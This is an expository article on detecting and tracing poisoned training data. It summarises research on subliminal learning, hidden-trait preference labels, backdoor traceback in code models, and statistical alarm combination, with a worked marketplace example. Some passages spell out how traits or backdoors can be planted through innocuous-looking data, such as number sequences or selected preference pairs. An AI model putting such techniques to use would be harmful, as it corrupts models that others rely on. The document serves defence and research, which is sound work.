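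The documents in the 2025 study would mostly pass this check, because each had different opening text and gibberish, with little in common besides the trigger. A search for long identical passages might catch more of them. Their openings came from real documents, so where the original is also in the corpus, the two begin with the same words and then diverge. But the search would also match many harmless pages, because legitimate websites often quote and copy each other.

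Source records show which site a document came from, but the site's owner may not have written the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who place text on web pages they don't own. That text must be collected and pass filtering before it reaches the corpus. The 2025 study bypassed collection and filtering by putting its documents straight into the training data, and Anthropic says getting chosen text into a dataset was already the attacker's main difficulty.

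The propaganda paper also reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. But if an attacker got edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, the upper estimate by Carlini and colleagues, a corpus of 260 million documents would still contain about 11,000 edited ones.

Comparing the dataset with an earlier verified copy narrows the search. If 5% of documents have changed since that copy was made, the owner has to examine 13 million instead of 260 million, and the poison rate among them is 20 times higher. Even then, only about one in 50,000 of those documents is poisoned, so the comparison is mainly useful for choosing where to apply the other checks.

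### Subliminal learning

Reading the text is no guarantee of finding the poison either. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, that it loves cats.
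2. Ask it to continue thousands of random-looking number sequences.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.

The student then often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not infer the animal by inspecting the numbers. The teacher's instruction very slightly changes the probability of each number, and a student that starts from the same model can pick up the pattern. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

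Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model, though later work has found some weak transfer between different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect also depends on the system prompt. A student that learned to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. Before training, the model named wolves 9% of the time.

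Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each of the model's weight matrices. A lower rank restricts the change more. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. But high-rank LoRA passed on the trait when large changes were penalised, and full fine-tuning did so with far more data, so an owner can't rely on full fine-tuning for protection.

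The effect also occurs in ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher, which passed strict content checks. The trained model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points after training on unrelated text and by 18 points after training on text that contradicted the preference. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on ordinary instructions and answers that works across different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. However, according to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the preference in these data, which may explain why the preference passes between models.

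### Recovering the hidden instruction

The teacher's instruction may be detectable even when no single answer looks suspicious. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, observe that the system prompt that best predicts the answers should be the one that produced them. If $s^*$ is that prompt and $p_s$ the model's distribution of answers under another prompt s, the average loss is

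$$L(s)=H(p_{s^*})+D_{KL}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)$$

The first term doesn't depend on s. The second measures how far the two distributions differ and is zero when s is the original prompt. Finding the best prompt among all possible texts is too hard, so the method, SALVE, looks for an approximate solution. It first replaces the prompt with adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then uses the model to turn these numbers into text, building it sentence by sentence and keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

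For number sequences, 18 of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered named the right animal, compared with seven for an older method and none for the others. SALVE also found the trait in datasets that did not change the student's behaviour. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unbiased numbers, SALVE named the animal whenever the mixture still affected the student. It was much less reliable when they had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt.

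SALVE can run before the student's training starts, unlike data attribution, which traces a trained model's behaviour back to its data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistent results with data attribution. The 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect on one model's preference for dogs as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and removing whole samples had little effect on another model.

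### Hidden traits in preference data

Preference labels can carry a hidden trait even when an unbiased model wrote all the answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five continuations of each number sequence. A judge, which was the same model with an instruction to love a certain animal, scored each continuation c by how much the instruction raised its probability:

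$$\Delta s(c)=\log p(c\mid\text{biased prompt})-\log p(c\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the swapped pairs decreased it. The effect was weakest for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per pair. The label does carry one bit, but their judge also selected which two of the five continuations to use. It was therefore choosing among 20 ordered pairs, which amounts to about 4.3 bits. If the owner picked the pairs at random and the judge only labelled them, the judge would be limited to one bit per pair.

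Selecting among existing preference pairs can be enough to strengthen a trait in a model. Logit-linear selection computes $\Delta s$ for both answers in each pair and keeps the pairs in which the chosen answer's value exceeds the rejected answer's by the most. Hu and colleagues used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for agreement with an instruction to flatter the user, and another 25,000 for an instruction to be evil. Training on either set strengthened the intended trait in all five models they tried, four of which were unrelated to the model used for the selection. Every pair was genuine and had its original label, so an audit for flipped labels would find none.

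For almost all of the models, at least one of three SALVE runs on the selected pairs produced a prompt from which another language model could predict the trait. Runs on randomly selected pairs almost never did. The method sometimes failed. For example, one prompt recovered from the flattery data was about recommending a film. An owner who knows which public dataset the pairs came from has a simpler option, which is to compare the pairs with that dataset and see that somebody had left out 97% of it.

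## Combining the checks and deciding whether an alarm means an attack

If tampering is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose attackers tamper with 1% of dataset releases, and a test detects 80% of the altered releases but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 releases, 100 are altered, and the test detects 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean releases. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are therefore due to tampering.

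Further evidence is easier to add using odds. The odds of tampering start at 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies them by the power divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 16 here:

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.80}{0.05}=\frac{16}{99},\qquad \frac{16}{99}\times\frac{0.80}{0.05}=\frac{256}{99}$$

A second independent alarm of the same quality raises the probability from 14% to 72%. If the second test raises no alarm, the odds are multiplied by 0.20/0.95 and the probability falls to 3%. These probabilities depend on the base rate, which nobody knows well. If attackers tamper with only 0.1% of releases, the probability after two alarms is just 20%.

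Reducing false alarms helps much more than increasing power. With perfect power, a single alarm would mean tampering 17% of the time instead of 14%. With the original power and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would mean tampering 62% of the time. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argues that false alarms also limit systems that detect computer break-ins, and estimates that these systems need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. A label audit of individual samples faces a similar problem. If 20 of 80,000 samples are poisoned and the audit wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it flags about 800 clean samples along with the poisoned ones.

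### Alarms with a common cause

The figure of 72% assumes that a false alarm from one test doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two tests on the same labels rarely meet this condition. If a batch happens to contain few cats, the chi-squared test and a binomial test on the cat class will both respond to the shortage. New instructions to annotators can set off a count test and a label audit together.

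Suppose the second test also raises an alarm 60% of the time when the first test's alarm is false, and 90% of the time when it is correct. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of tampering by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 14% to 20%.

A label test and an access log are closer to independent, because chance variation in the labels doesn't cause writes from unexpected accounts. But one harmless event can still set off both, such as an engineer correcting 500 labels by hand one evening. An owner could check for such links by running both methods on past clean releases. However, two independent tests at the 5% level would both raise a false alarm on average only once in 400 releases, and few owners have that many.

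### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

If several tests give p-values, the owner can combine them into one. Stouffer's method, which Cheng and colleagues used for their keyed tests, adds up the equivalent numbers of standard deviations. Fisher's method adds up logarithms:

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\ln p_i$$

If nobody has tampered with the data and the tests are independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2ℓ degrees of freedom. The table compares the two methods against the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies the smaller p-value by two.

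| The two p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 and 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Stouffer's method works best when several tests each give weak evidence, as when an attacker makes a small change to every batch. But an unremarkable result from one test can cancel a strong result from another. Fisher's method is less affected by this, so it is better when an attack may leave only one kind of trace. *Comparison of Several Tests for Combining Several Independent Tests* (Bhandary and Zhang, 2011) found that Fisher's method had the most power in a simulation of one testing problem. In other simulations, a version of Stouffer's method that gives larger samples more weight has done better.

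Both methods assume that the tests are independent, and *Comparison of methods in the metap package* (Dewey, 2024) makes the same assumption in comparing a wider range of methods. If the two p-values of 0.05 came from practically the same test, the combined p-value should still be 0.05, not 0.017 or 0.010. Bonferroni remains valid when the tests are related, and the table shows that it loses nothing when one result is very strong. For evidence without a p-value, such as an unexplained login, the owner has to estimate how many times more often it occurs with tampering than without, and multiply the odds of tampering by that ratio.

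### Which check can detect which attack

In the table, "yes" means that the attack leaves a trace that the check can detect, and the words after it describe what may hide the trace. The reference test compares only the samples' content, not their labels.

| Attack | Class counts | Label audit | Reference test | Snapshot comparison | Timestamps and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way flips | Yes; too few flips, unknown balance | Yes; overlapping classes | No; content unchanged | Yes; many ordinary corrections | Yes; forged or missing records |
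| Balanced flips | Not in the totals; sometimes by contributor | Yes; overlapping classes | No; content unchanged | Yes; many ordinary corrections | Yes; forged or missing records |
| Injected mislabelled samples | Yes; few samples, or labels spread over all classes | Yes; similar injected samples with matching labels | Yes, if content is unusual; low poison rate | Yes, as additions; many ordinary additions | Yes; arrival by the normal route |
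| Clean-label samples | Only if many are added to one class | Usually no; labels fit | Yes; low poison rate, content designed to pass | Yes for altered samples; new ones have no earlier version | Yes for edits in storage; arrival by the normal route |
| Poison present before the snapshot | Yes for unbalanced attacks; expected balance taken from the same data | Yes for wrong labels; overlapping classes | Yes for unusual content; reference from the same poisoned source | No; hashes match | Only if the logs go back far enough |
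| Authorised insider | Yes, by contributor; few or balanced flips | Yes for wrong labels; overlapping classes | Yes for unusual content; low poison rate | Yes for later edits; labels false from the start, or a falsely signed manifest | Yes; the write is permitted |

Checks work best in combination when they miss different attacks. For example, a count test and Bowker's test both miss balanced flips, so running both does no more to rule out those flips than running one.

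### From first alarm to decision

An online marketplace trains a model to recognise photographs of prohibited goods. The new release of its training set has 40,000 photographs, of which about 4,000 should be labelled "prohibited" and the rest "allowed". In past releases, the number labelled "prohibited" has had a standard deviation of 80. The new release has 3,760, which is three standard deviations too few. The p-value of 0.003 triggers an alarm, but a pipeline fault, annotator error, a genuine shift in the data or an attack could each have reduced the count.

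The owner runs a label audit, which normally finds about 150 photographs labelled "allowed" that look prohibited. This time it finds 368. The excess of 218 is close to the shortage of 240. A genuine shift is an unlikely explanation, because if sellers had offered fewer prohibited goods, the labels would still fit the photographs. The other three explanations remain possible, since each produces wrong labels.

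Next, the owner compares the release with a manifest made after the annotators finished. All the photographs are the same, which rules out a genuine shift. But 244 labels have changed from "prohibited" to "allowed" and seven have changed the other way. The manifest had 3,997 prohibited labels, so these changes account for the present total exactly. The original annotators' mistakes would already be in the manifest, so they didn't cause the changes.

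The log contains 251 label changes, one for each difference. Someone using a reviewer's account made 244 of them by hand over two evenings, with the normal review tool. Other staff made the remaining seven, all to "prohibited", as approved corrections. The pipeline wrote nothing to the label file during those two evenings, so if the log is genuine, a pipeline fault didn't cause the 244 changes. They could still be an attack or an honest mistake by the reviewer.

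The owner mixes the 244 photographs with 244 random ones whose "allowed" labels have not changed, and asks two experts to label them all without seeing the existing labels. The experts agree that 232 of the changed photographs are prohibited, but only five of the unchanged ones. Almost all of the reviewer's changes were therefore wrong, and 231 of them involved folding knives from one seller.

### Why the labels do not reveal intent

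The marketplace had recently begun to allow kitchen knives. The reviewer may have thought that the new rule covered folding knives too, or the seller may have paid for the changes. The 244 labels are equally likely under both explanations, so they don't change the odds between them, and a smaller p-value would not help to decide.

If the reviewer also handled folding knives from other sellers and left them "prohibited", a misunderstanding is less likely. The login address, messages from the seller and the reviewer's explanation of the two evenings may also help explain the changes. Meanwhile, the owner can suspend the account's write access, copy the logs and restore the labels without deciding whether the changes were malicious.

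Harm to a model doesn't prove intent either. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) studied Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 ordinary examples for fine-tuning language models. They compared the gradient of each example with the gradients of unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched most closely. When they trained models on the rest, the success rate of an automated method of getting past the models' safety training fell by up to 22%. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, and nobody had put them there to cause harm.

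### Relabelling a random sample

If experts find no wrong labels in a random sample, this also limits how much poison there can be. At a poison rate of r, the probability that s random samples contain no poison is

$$(1-r)^s\approx e^{-rs}$$

If a fraction r of the examples is poisoned, a random sample of 3/r examples has about a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned example.

| Poison rate | Random samples needed |
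|---|---|
| 3% | 100 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.025% | 12,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

These numbers hold only if the experts recognise every poison they see. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, professional annotators missed about 86% of poisoned images when only the content had changed. With that miss rate, if 0.3% of the data is poisoned, an owner would need about 7,100 samples instead of 1,000 to have the same chance of recognising a poison.

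The experts will also find honest mistakes. Suppose an attacker has flipped 150 of 50,000 labels. At the average error rate of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues found, a random sample of 1,000 labels would contain about 33 honest mistakes and three flips. The sample becomes more useful if the owner draws it from labels that another check has flagged. If an audit's 2,000 most suspicious labels include 90 of the flips, the poison rate in that group is 4.5%, and a random sample of 67 has about a 95% chance of including at least one flip. The owner still needs a separate sample from the other 48,000 labels, because the first one gives no information about them.

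### Deletion, relabelling or a return to the snapshot

| Remedy | Best suited to | Cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete suspicious samples | Injected or altered samples | Loss of clean samples that look suspicious | Poison that no check flagged |
| Relabel suspicious samples | Flipped labels | Expert time, and possible new errors | Clean-label poison, whose labels already look correct |
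| Return to a verified snapshot | Any change since the snapshot | Loss of genuine additions and corrections | Poison that was there before the snapshot |

Deletion is the simplest remedy when the correct label is uncertain or the content itself is poisoned, but it can also help the attacker. If the marketplace deleted the 244 photographs, its model would have fewer examples of prohibited folding knives to learn from and might miss more of these knives. Relabelling avoids this problem when the labels were flipped.

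Of the three remedies, only returning to the snapshot removes undiscovered poison that was added after it. The owner can recover most of the lost work by reapplying the approved changes. The marketplace would restore all its labels from the manifest and then repeat the seven approved corrections. If there are many new samples, the owner has to check them again before adding them back, since they may include the poison.

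After any of these remedies, retraining the model and testing it on the affected inputs is worthwhile, because the share of flipped labels found only roughly indicates how well the cleaned data will protect the model.

### Tracing a misbehaving model back to its data

Sometimes the first alarm comes from a trained model, when it gives a strange answer. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues describe how to find the training samples responsible, starting from a single misclassified input:

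1. For each training sample, calculate the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class the same probability for that sample. This estimates how the model would change if it forgot the sample.
2. Divide the samples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster while keeping its performance on the rest of the data.
4. Check whether the copy still makes the mistake with at least the same confidence. If so, that cluster is innocent and can be set aside.
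5. Divide the remaining samples again, and stop when neither part can be set aside.

The method works with groups of samples because a single poisoned sample may have hardly any effect. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the model's loss for the attacker's intended answer was 0.09. A higher loss means the model is less likely to give that answer. The loss fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one.

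Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method had a precision (the share of flagged samples that are poison) of at least 98.4% and found at least 96.8% of the poison. These combinations included clean-label attacks, for which two older checks based on neighbours and outliers had a precision of only 34% to 58%. Attackers who tried to confuse the clustering could lower the precision to about 94%, but this also made their attacks much less successful.

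The method can also help decide whether a mistake comes from poisoning. An ordinary error depends on much of the training data, so forgetting either cluster should change the error. If neither cluster can be set aside in the first round, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning was not the cause. They tested this on 100 ordinary errors for each of five datasets and on inputs designed to fool a clean model, and had no false alarms.

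*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces poison in language models that suggest code to programmers. The method starts with an unsafe suggestion and uses a language model to describe its unsafe logic. A second model finds the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code, and the language model then checks whether each contains the same logic. In most of the experiments, 20 poisoned files were hidden among 80,000 clean ones, a poison rate of 0.025%. The method missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the method from *Poison Forensics* missed between 17% and 89%. Removing the files it identified reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. However, the method relies on the poisoned files resembling the unsafe output, so it would probably not find the number sequences used in subliminal learning.

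Even here, most alarms can be false because poisoned files are rare. In one test, the method wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 clean files does little harm, but accusing the people who wrote them could do a lot.

Several other methods rank training samples by their estimated influence on an answer:

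- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare a language model's internal representations, and the gradients of those representations, for the bad answer and for each training example. For backdoors in three models, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poison, compared with less than 8% for six older gradient methods.
- *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval of the responsible images for a backdoor in 1% of CIFAR-10.
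- Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace an attack to the devices responsible when many devices train a shared model without sending in their data.

Tracing bad behaviour to training data is harder when the two look nothing alike. Reddy and colleagues tested models that gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after training on insecure code. They ranked 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how well their gradients matched those answers. The AUROC was 0.865 for one model but 0.604 for another, which is too low to single out individual examples.

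Different methods of estimating influence often rank the same model's training samples differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximation errors are only part of the reason. One method may estimate the effect of removing a sample and retraining the model, while another estimates the effect of one more training step on that sample. These differences changed the rankings even in a simple classifier for which influence could be calculated accurately, and in one case two rankings were almost unrelated. Removing the suspected samples and retraining is therefore a more direct check than comparing rankings.

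Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also exploit traceback by designing a misclassification that makes an innocent supplier's data look responsible. Gao and colleagues assume that users report unsafe code honestly, and suggest having a person review the reports to filter out invented ones. Before blaming anyone, an owner needs reliable records of where the samples came from and a person to check the conclusion.

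### Repairing the trained model

Retraining on cleaned data can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effects of poisoning from a trained model. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 90.2% accurate when trained on clean data. Flipping the labels of up to half of the samples reduced its accuracy to between 86.1% and 45.4%. The paper's method recovered much of the lost accuracy without using the correct labels, but it required a list of the poisoned samples.

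Forgetting works much less well when some of the poison is unidentified. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the owner has found less than 80% of it. *Potion* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which two leading methods failed to remove poison and a third had limited success but severely damaged the model. Retraining without the known poison is not a complete solution either, because the model still learns from the rest. *Delta-Influence* therefore focuses on finding more of the poison first, and reports doing this better than five other detection methods.
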